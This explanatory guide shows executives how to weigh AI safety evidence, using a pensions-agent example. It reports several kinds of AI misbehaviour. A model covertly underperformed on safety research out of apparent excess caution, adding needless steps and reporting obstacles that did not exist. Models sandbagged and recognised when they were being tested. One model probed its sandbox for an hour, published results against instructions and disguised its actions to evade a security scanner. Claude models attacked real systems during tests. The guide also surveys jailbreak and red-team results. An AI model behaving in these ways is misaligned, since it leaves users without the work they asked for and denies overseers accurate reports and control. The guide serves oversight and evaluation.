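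Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how long they reason before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that, for its August 2026 update to ChatGPT, the company measured safety at the lowest reasoning setting in deployment and capability at the highest. The low setting covers the vast majority of use, and the high one gives the best estimate of what the model could do. Both choices are sensible, but a customer who plans to run the model at high effort won't be using the setting that produced the safety scores. That customer should ask for the safety tests to be repeated at the planned setting.

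### When the model recognises the test

Test recognition is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A driver who notices the examiner in the passenger seat will probably keep to the speed limit, so the examiner learns little about how that person drives alone.

Testers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions this in its written reasoning, the text it produces before answering. In 2025 Apollo Research found such remarks in 0.9% of samples from OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.3% from o3. In its tests of Astra a year later, the figure was 41.1% at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The two sets of tests differ, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the rise. In the later tests, GPT-5.5 reached 27.7% at the same high setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against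 Astra's alignment, because the model recognised tests so often and testing lasted only three days.

These counts are probably too low. Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so the true rate may be higher, as Transformer pointed out. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found still more signs of recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra.

A decision maker needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested, but developers seldom report this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. The company reported internal signs of recognition in 43% of audit transcripts but said little about how recognition affected the model's behaviour.

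peralice took a task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one sentence telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one deliberately chosen change, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But it shows that a model's score can depend heavily on whether it has been told about the test, and a buyer can repeat the experiment without access to the model's inner workings. The pensions company could give its agent the same letters twice, once labelled as a test and once as ordinary work.

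Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated world, where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by writing malicious code for other people's software projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade internet access. Its reasoning often mentioned that the world might be simulated. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as simulated, these results overstate the danger. The institute could not tell whether it does, and noted that other models had attacked parts of real systems after wrongly calling them simulated.

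Sometimes it is best to discard a test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding full results on blackmail and other extreme behaviour by Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and the tests were mostly variations on three scenarios, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations. The decision was sound, but it leaves part of the safety case without evidence.

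### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. It is a particular problem for inability arguments, because a model that hides a dangerous ability gets the same low score as one that lacks it.

OpenAI told Astra to sandbag (deliberately underperform) to test whether it could do so undetected. On 400 questions about dangerous knowledge, the model lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the researchers also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

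This shows that Astra can sandbag when instructed to, but not that it does so of its own accord. It still weakens any reassurance based on nobody having noticed sandbagging. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its monitoring had found no sandbagging in one of its own models. How reassuring that is depends on how often the monitoring would have caught sandbagging, so a board should ask for that figure.

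Disagreement between testers is another warning sign. On OpenAI's own tests of the more basic biological abilities, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and held back. The testers may also have used different questions, or one may have been better at drawing out the model's abilities. Whatever the reason, OpenAI's lower score is weak evidence that the models have stopped improving at biology.

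### Covert underperformance on safety research

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of a model quietly doing less than it could. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI first noticed the problem in GPT-6 Astra on August 20, two weeks before releasing the model. On safety research, Astra added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, until the researcher switched to a different model.

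OpenAI then built matched pairs of coding tasks. The code in each pair was technically identical. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Graders marked the work against a list of items that the model couldn't see. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

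The matching makes this result persuasive, because nobody could have told from a score of 10% alone whether the test was hard, the model was weak, or the model was holding back.

The researchers next removed groups of runs to see what would close the gap.

| Runs remaining in the comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| After removing open refusals | 5 |
| After also removing runs whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
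| After also removing runs whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Ethical doubt is therefore associated with the underperformance, though the tasks that provoke doubt may differ from other tasks in other ways. Most of the gap remained after the researchers removed every run in which the model openly refused or wrote down a decision to withhold help. A monitor that looks only for such statements would miss this remaining underperformance.

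thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI as saying that in most of the sessions that first raised concern, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the underperformance. In employees' daily use, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it would withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capability requests. Those figures are minimums because they exclude any such decisions the model didn't write down.

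In September, the UK AI Security Institute had found no instances in its own tests of Astra sabotaging safety research. The two results are compatible, because the institute used a simulated company and looked for a narrow range of bad behaviour. But a board relying on the earlier result would have had little warning of the later one.

The cause is still unclear. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. In certain tests, one of the graders that scored the model's work in training gave higher scores for quietly withholding help than for openly refusing or helping fully, but OpenAI could not establish that this caused the gap. It found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research as a strategy, and thought the most likely explanation was excessive caution. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which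 is consistent with that explanation.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon argued that the model was merely uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to misbehave. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher, replied that a well-aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. Nanda's point matters more to decision makers because they can work around a refusal if the model is open about it, but may never find out if the model hides it.

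The study is also relevant to safety cases that developers prepare using AI. IT之家 reports that Astra sometimes filtered out test samples in safety evaluations without clearly explaining why. If a model like this helped write or run the tests, the developer should say who checked its work and how.

### What an executive should receive with a score

Any score in a safety case should come with five facts. For the test of 300 letters, they might look like this:

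| Fact | Pensions example |
|---|---|
| Sample | 300 different letters, drawn at random from last year's English-language post; no wrong drafts |
| Conditions | The version and effort setting that the clerks will use; no label marking the letters as a test; nobody has checked whether the agent recognised it |
| Elicitation effort | Two engineers spent three days improving the instructions; they did not try to make the agent misbehave |
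| Known invalid runs | 12 further letters left out because the scans failed to load |
| Strongest conclusion allowed | For letters like these, under these conditions, the test rules out an error rate above about 1% with 95% confidence; it does not show that the agent matches the clerks' 0.04% |

The supplier should set the rule for discarding runs before anyone sees the results. If one of those 12 letters had produced a wrong draft and the supplier had counted it, the upper bound would be about 1.6% instead of 1%.

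## When real use differs from the tests

After launch, the pensions agent will receive letters unlike the 300 in the supplier's test. This kind of change is called a distribution shift, and a system is robust to it if it works about as well after the change as before. A good average score is weak evidence of that.

Suppose the pensions agent reads typed letters well and handwritten ones badly. The company then takes over a fund whose members are older and mostly write by hand.

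| Type of letter | Errors per 100,000 | Letters a year before | Errors before | Letters a year after | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 20 | 95,000 | 19 | 75,000 | 15 |
| Handwritten | 340 | 5,000 | 17 | 25,000 | 85 |
| All | | 100,000 | 36 | 100,000 | 100 |

The agent hasn't changed, but it now makes almost three times as many mistakes. It used to do better than the clerks, who get 40 in 100,000 letters wrong. The agent gets 340 in 100,000 handwritten letters wrong and 20 in 100,000 of the rest, so it does worse than the clerks once more than 6.25% of letters are handwritten. This assumes that the clerks' error rate stays at 40, which favours the clerks, since people misread handwriting too. The original test would almost certainly have missed the problem, because a random sample of 300 letters would contain only about 15 handwritten ones. A board should therefore ask for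 results by subgroup, and for each subgroup's share of the work.

### Four changes an executive can recognise

The new fund brought different users. This kind of change is easy to overlook because the software hasn't changed, and the people who sign a takeover rarely talk to the people who tested the agent.

Tasks can change too, often by getting longer. A clerk who trusts the agent with one letter will soon give it a whole backlog. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will finish ten steps without error 99% of the time, but a thousand steps only 37% of the time. Tests of long tasks are scarce. When the independent evaluator METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, only five of the 228 test tasks would have taken a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude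 Mythos*.

New tools and permissions can make an old mistake more harmful. If the IT department clears a queue by letting the agent release small payments, the agent's error rate stays the same, but clerks no longer catch its errors. The safeguards argument then fails, possibly because of a routine request that no board member saw.

A new model version can be better in some ways and worse in others. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate at which the model misstated or invented the results of its tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, while needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to 18. Rates also varied considerably while a single model was in use, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated the model's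 standing instructions. A buyer who records only the model's name could miss a change like that.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested Deployment Simulation, a method the company published in June 2026. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off just after a message from the user. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind became the forecast for how often it would occur after release. Once the model was released, the researchers graded real conversations in the same way and compared the results with the forecasts.

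OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was therefore 15 or 6.7 in 100,000, and half of the forecasts were further off.

Because the conversations are real, models are also less likely to recognize that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all conventional tests. The replays were also better than OpenAI's usual tests at predicting whether a type of forbidden content would become more or less common. Among types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were right in 12 of 13 cases and the usual tests in 7.

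For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their replays with a forecast that takes far less work: assuming that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. The replays were closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. They were also closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially, which are the ones a decision maker most wants to know about, but nobody can identify those categories before release.

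The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted that the rate would fall from 11 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. They calculated that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for later versions of the method, but a board has to judge a forecast by the software that produced it. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 is decent support for a claim that the true rate is below 100 per 100,000, but poor support for a claim that it is below 12.

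OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but a service with a hundred million conversations a day would produce ten such failures daily. Old conversations also can't show how people will use tools they did not have at the time. The sample excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, so a bank that plans to upload contracts should not assume the forecasts apply to its own use.

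Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and networks that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another model simulate those systems' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, using GPT-5.5 as the new model. At first, a judge shown a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only network services, the judge made this mistake 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

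OpenAI later used the method on GPT-6 Astra, with 54,218 internal tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautioned that these counts don't directly measure safety outside the company, because customers' work differs from its employees' work. The replays were also less convincing this time. The judge mistook them for real runs 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them. An executive can reasonably conclude that Astra is the safer of the two for work like OpenAI's own, but the figures are much weaker evidence about safety in a pensions office.

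The pensions company could do a version of this. It has last year's letters and knows which accounts the money should have gone to, so it can run a new version of the agent on those letters before any clerk uses it. Outsiders without such records can use public conversations, though their estimates are less accurate. Estimates from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data.

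### Failures that appeared only in long tasks

In July 2026 OpenAI reported on some employees' use of a model built to work on one problem for very long periods. The model, which had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, often kept trying when it met a restriction. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user.

In one case, the model found a better way to train a small language model as part of a public contest. Its user had told it to post the results only on the company's internal chat, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to publish them on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions that cut it off from the outside world, found one and published the results. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions, and the model disguised what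 it was doing to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this behaviour. The hour matters because a twenty-minute test would probably have shown the model staying within its limits.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access. In one of the missed cases, the model had tried and failed, for no good reason, to access other employees' computing resources. A board might not have called that low severity, so it should ask to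 see examples as well as ratings.

Tests built from past incidents are good evidence about those incidents but much weaker evidence about the next one. On July 20, OpenAI wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. The next day, it disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Both statements can be true, because the first covered internal use of one model and the break-in happened during an evaluation. But anyone who took the first statement to cover OpenAI's models in general would have been badly misled.

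### Assumptions about the setting need evidence too

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. It believed this, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by late July, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

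Intrusions occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The useful figure is the rate among only those runs where the connection was actually open, which could be far higher.

The office of US Rep. Casar asked Anthropic what period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. These are good questions, and asking them takes no technical training. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, whose records were among those the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

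Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had attributed the intrusions mainly to the open connection and to the models' belief that everything they met was part of the exercise. By September it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. When researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still continued the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that it had seen no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its tests before release. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

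The staff were wrong about the setting, and the tests incorrectly predicted how the model would behave in it. Either error alone would probably have done little damage. The safety of the tests depended on the claim that the test environment had no internet access, but people had treated that claim as background information.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It now expects outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, to check that each exercise can be solved, and to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the tester is mistaken and the model does have access.

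The pensions case contains a similar assumption, that the agent cannot release payments. This should be a sub-claim with its own evidence, such as a dated record that IT staff tried to release a payment from the agent's account and failed. A diagram of the permissions isn't enough, because it shows only how they are supposed to work.

### Recording what the approval covers

The page that the decision maker signs should state the operating envelope (the conditions the system is approved for), what nobody has tested, and which changes would void the approval.

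| Part of the envelope | What the evidence covers | Untested | Change that voids the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 trained clerks | Temporary staff | Anyone else gets access |
| Tasks | Changes of bank details; English-language post, 5% handwritten | Letters from newly acquired funds | A new type of task, or more than 6% handwritten letters in a month |
| Tools and permissions | Drafting only | Use of email or payment systems | Any new tool, database or permission |
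| Model | One named version, with fixed instructions and effort setting | Later versions | The supplier or the company changes any of these |
| Setting | IT staff confirmed on 3 March that the agent's account cannot release payments | Whether the block survives software updates | A check fails, or nobody repeats it after an update |

The company has to have a way to detect each of these changes. Someone has to count the handwritten letters every month, and the contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing the model or its standing instructions. If the supplier won't agree, the company can't keep the promise in the last column of the "Model" row, and the board should know this before it votes.

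Voiding an approval means the agent stops, or returns to the last approved arrangement, until the decision maker decides again. That decision needn't require a whole new case. If handwriting passes 6%, the company could test a few thousand handwritten letters and keep the rest of the evidence unchanged. Giving the agent permission to release payments would need much more work, because the safety argument depends on the agent not having that permission.

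An author can also state which changes the case is meant to cover. In 2025, Anthropic assessed the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage people's work. It argued that the assessment also applied to future models within a specified "scope of applicability", as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes. This is sensible because a developer that reopens the whole case for every small update will soon stop taking the process seriously. But someone outside the team that wants to release a new model should judge whether it falls within the scope.

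### Staged release or more testing first

A list of changes that would void the safety case will not include the ones nobody foresaw. OpenAI learned from its long-running model that developers should release in stages, starting with a few closely watched users and keeping the ability to pause. The alternative is to test more broadly before anyone uses the system, which finds different problems than a staged release does.

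A month's trial with twenty of the 200 clerks would cover about 830 letters. At 36 errors per 100,000 letters, the agent would make 0.3 errors on average, so the trial would reveal almost nothing about its accuracy. Running the agent on all of last year's 100,000 letters should reveal about 36 errors without any pensioner losing money. But a trial might show within a week whether clerks stop reading the drafts or start using the agent for work that nobody approved, which old letters can't show.

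Staged release works best when people can undo the harm. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its model had published on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen them and used the method in their own entries. Nobody was hurt, but the company could not undo the disclosure. If the worst outcome of a first stage is severe and permanent, limiting the number of users makes it less likely but no less severe.

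Testing first has its own risks. Anthropic's models broke into real companies during tests, while running without the safeguards that protect its released products. A first stage can also mislead if it is too easy. The pensions company would learn more by starting at an office that handles the new fund's post than at its best-run office, with its keenest clerks and a fund whose members type their letters. It could cap the size of the pensions involved and have a clerk check each change by telephone before any money moves.

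## How to weigh red-team findings

Members of a new pension fund who write by hand mean no harm, but a fraudster who forges a letter wants the agent to fail and will keep changing the letter until it does. A red team plays the fraudster's part before launch. Unlike a fixed test, a red team can adapt its attempts to the system it is testing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

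A model can do well in ordinary safety tests and still behave unsafely when someone attacks it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats safety in ordinary use and robustness under attack as related but separate properties. A board that has seen only ordinary test results knows little about what a fraudster could get the model to do.

### What a success proves and a failure doesn't

A red team shows that a weakness exists if it gets the pensions agent to draft a payment to a criminal's account and can do it again on the version the clerks will use. If the team fails, the board has learned only that this team didn't find a weakness with the time and tools it had. The failed search doesn't put an upper bound on the error rate, as a clean run on randomly chosen letters would, because attackers don't choose their letters at random.

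Red teams can get very different results from the same model, as two sets of tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show. Both teams looked for general bypasses. A bypass, or jailbreak, gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent, and a general or "universal" one works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research organisation FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on the model in July 2026 and that none was a general bypass. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found general bypasses for hacking tasks in every round of its tests, often within hours.

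Both results can be right. FAR.AI chose its attacks in advance and submitted them as a customer would. The institute's testers could read OpenAI's exact policies, follow the reasoning of the monitor that checks answers, and see immediately what it had flagged. By the time OpenAI launched the model, a few days before FAR.AI's tests, it had also worked to fix the bypasses the institute reported. But the institute expected further testing to find similar bypasses, and an executive who had seen only FAR.AI's result could easily have concluded that the model was secure.

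### Why "99% blocked" can mislead

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. As with the test letters, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the supplier's safeguards stop 99% of forged letters, the chance p that any one letter gets through is 0.01. A gang that sends 100 letters has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through.

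| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, 99% blocked | Chance of at least one success, 99.9% blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

A supplier should report the chance that at least one attack succeeds over as many attempts as a real attacker could make. OpenAI uses a similar approach in one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which the model passes only if it stays safe in every one of a set number of attempts. The security-testing firm Gray Swan also tested Astra against repeated attacks, using instructions planted in material that an agent reads while working. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

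Astra is clearly the stronger of the two, but 15 attempts is not many. Its chance of resisting all 15 is 91.5%. Since 100 attempts is about 6.7 batches of 15, its chance of resisting all 100 would be about 0.915^6.7, or 55%, which leaves a 45% chance that at least one attack succeeds. The true chance of success for attacks of this sort is probably lower than 45%, because the scenarios differed in difficulty and an attacker can fail at a hard one indefinitely.

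The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. If the agent always treats the same letter the same way, sending it 100 times works no better than sending it once, and the formula overstates the risk. If the fraudster learns from each failure, later letters are more likely to work, and the formula understates the risk. I would worry more about the learning, but the pensions company can limit it by telling senders as little as possible about why it rejected a letter.

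How much one success matters depends on what the attacker can do with it. At a 1% success rate, 100 forged letters produce one wrong draft on average. If a clerk doesn't catch it, the company loses one pension's payments. A general bypass is worse because whoever finds it once can reuse and share it.

### What makes findings comparable

*Securing the AI Agent* (2026), a framework for testing agents, provides evidence, a severity rating and a remedy for each finding, and reports the total number of test conversations as a measure of effort. Decision makers need a little more information to compare findings.

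| Measure | What the red team should state | Pensions example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | What would happen if the attack worked in real use | One pension goes to a criminal, if the clerk also misses it |
| Effort and expertise | Hours, money and skill needed to find it | Two days; no technical training |
| Breadth | Whether it works on one request or many | Works for any pensioner |
| Repeatability | How often it works when someone tries it again | 14 times out of 20 |
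| Access | What the team could see or use that an attacker couldn't | The agent's drafts |
| Retest | Whether anyone attacked the fix, and how | The original failed 20 times out of 20; 3 of 30 variations still worked |

The last row of the example describes a partial fix. Calling this finding "resolved" in a report would be misleading, because the fix works for the original letter but does not fully remove the weakness.

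Testers define severity and breadth differently. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. A board can't settle that dispute without knowing what each side means by "jailbreak". In the human red-teaming exercise in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), participants had to find one strategy that worked across eight forbidden requests, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. FAR.AI required success on at least 75% of 72 requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking, so adding the "general bypasses" from both would give a meaningless total.

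It also matters who assigns the severity rating. When an outside tester saw Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment, Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The rating may well be right, but it came from the company that was releasing the model.

### Measuring the effort

The pensions case claims that a fraudster cannot *easily* trick the agent. Without a measure of effort, nobody can say whether that is true.

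In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute reported finding general bypasses in every system it had tested. That result alone would have made the systems look equally weak. But the institute also timed its experts as they looked for a way to get answers about biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. They got past the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and a new attack, about 40 times the effort.

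This is progress, but the comparison covers only two systems and one of the best-defended subjects. The institute found bypasses much more easily in other subjects, and basic, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models weren't reliably better at resisting attacks, so a buyer shouldn't assume that the newest model is the hardest to break.

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI measured the effort of finding a bypass in dollars. They imagined an attacker who tries each attack on a few requests, drops the weak ones and tests the rest thoroughly. They estimated that finding one general bypass would cost about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported a lower bound on the cost of $14,200 in each of the five areas they tested. I think this is the right way to report a clean result,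 because it doesn't present a failure to find a bypass as proof that the model is safe.

However, the bound applies only to someone with FAR.AI's tools who picks attacks at random from FAR.AI's collection. It is weak evidence about an expert who invents new ones. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can work better against well-defended systems but cost more to run. The dollar figures are useful for ranking models but are not what a criminal would pay.

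Expertise made a large difference even with the same tools and models. Of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, 63 (about 6%) were general bypasses for Grok 4.5 and 18 (about 2%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 attacks assembled by one experienced red-teamer, 385 (77%) were general bypasses for Grok and 231 (about 46%) for Gemini.

Two models with the same final test result can also differ in how much effort an attacker needs. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) records which strategy in a series first succeeds on each harmful request, and plots the total share of requests that have succeeded after each strategy. Suppose two models both reach 80% after ten strategies, but one was at 60% after the first strategy and the other at only 5%. A casual attacker would get much further with the first model, but a board that receives only the final 80% wouldn't know this.

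### Old attacks and new ones

After fixing a weakness, developers keep the attack that exposed it and try it again on later versions. This practice, called regression testing, catches old weaknesses that return when someone retrains the model or changes a filter. It takes little effort and every developer should do it, but passing these tests is only weak evidence that the system will resist attacks nobody has tried yet.

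OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for general bypasses of GPT-5.6's safeguards. With the best one, an attacker could complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, an attacker using the same bypass could complete none. This is strong evidence that the fix worked against that attack, but the UK institute still expected to find other bypasses.

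The same thing happened with Astra two months later. OpenAI tried earlier bypasses on the new model, and none of the previously reported bypasses for hacking produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). Systematic variations on known attacks also failed. New searches then found more bypasses, and OpenAI added protections against them. If OpenAI had stopped before those searches, it would have had a clean report on a model with undiscovered weaknesses.

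Outside researchers saw a similar pattern in Anthropic's models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts covering 7,826 harmful aims. Three other models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Most successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's answers, while fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked.

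Old attacks can also exaggerate an improvement. On one set of biology attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 5.8% and Astra to 97.3%. OpenAI had generated the attacks to defeat earlier models, so Sol was bound to score poorly. Half of the attacks came from a system that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes Astra's score more convincing, but part of the gap still comes from how OpenAI chose the attacks.

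### Who should do the searching, and where

A serious release needs red-teaming by internal teams, external teams and automated systems. Internal teams know the system best and have full access to it, but they work for the company that wants to release it. External teams bring different approaches and have less reason to protect the product, though they often have little time. Automated systems can try more attacks than any group of people and can run again after every update, but they are limited to the methods their designers gave them.

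OpenAI gave four private firms more than a month with GPT-5.6, and says it dealt with all their findings before launch. It has used such firms over several releases, so they don't have to relearn the system each time. But a firm hoping for the next contract may be reluctant to embarrass its client. A government institute has less reason to worry about that, and in this case it was the institute that expected more bypasses.

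More access usually makes a red team's search stronger, so a clean result is better evidence when the team could see the monitor's reasoning than when it couldn't. A finding that depended on that access may be harder for a criminal to reproduce, so decision makers can fairly discount it somewhat.

A red team's scope matters as much as its access. FAR.AI's expert-assembled attacks included ten general bypasses for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas. A red team told to test only biology would have reported an improvement. OpenAI's biology attacks on Sol and Astra were limited in a different way, because they tested the models without the filters that protect the public product. Sol's 5.8% therefore does not show what a ChatGPT user could get.

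A supplier that has spent months testing whether its model will help with weapons may never have tested how it handles a forged pension letter. The pensions company should hire its own testers for that, preferably people who have investigated fraud. They should test the whole process, including how clerks perform when they are tired late in the afternoon. They don't need access to the inside of the model, because a fraudster won't have it either.

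### Reading "no critical findings"

"No critical findings" in a red-team summary can mean that a skilled team searched for months and found only trivial faults, or that two people looked for an afternoon. It can also mean that the team found serious faults and someone rated them below "critical", or that the developer fixed them before writing the summary.

OpenAI reports that four private firms found no bypasses in Astra that met its severity criteria. To qualify, an attack had to get past OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI then checked how much of its ability the model retained. These criteria are sensible, but the result doesn't show that Astra has no bypasses. OpenAI's own searches had already found some that helped develop exploits.

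A useful version for the pensions board would read: "Two fraud investigators spent ten days on the agent and sent it 400 forged letters. Four produced a wrong draft, and clerks caught three of those. The investigators did not test telephone requests or letters in other languages." A board member can then see that a wrong payment would have gone out, and can ask what has changed since.

A developer can also make a reasonable safety claim while acknowledging that bypasses exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk of the company's models helping individuals or small groups obtain known chemical or biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible". Anthropic tested its filters by red-teaming them and paying outsiders to report weaknesses, but it also relied on fixing the bypasses it found, vetting users who get exemptions, and searching for general bypasses already in circulation.

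Developers sometimes object that publishing a long list of findings punishes those who search honestly, and they are right if boards just count findings. Suppose one supplier reports two findings after two people spent a day each, and another reports 25 after five people spent 30 working days each. The first list is shorter, but the first team found one weakness per person-day of work, while the second found one every six person-days. If the second team found nothing serious in its last two weeks, that is further reassurance. The first team stopped after a day, so nobody knows what it would have found with more time.

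The board should consider how hard the team searched when it judges the findings, and ask when the team found its last serious one and how hard it was to find. If the board rewards the shortest list, suppliers will learn to search less. But if the 25 findings include a severe weakness that remains unfixed, such as a way to send any pension to any account, the board should refuse or limit the deployment, however thorough the search was.

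## What interpretability adds to the case

Ordinary tests and red teams judge a model by its outputs. An agent that drafts letters carefully because it has recognised a test looks the same to them as one that is always careful. Interpretability might help evaluators tell the two apart by examining what happens inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

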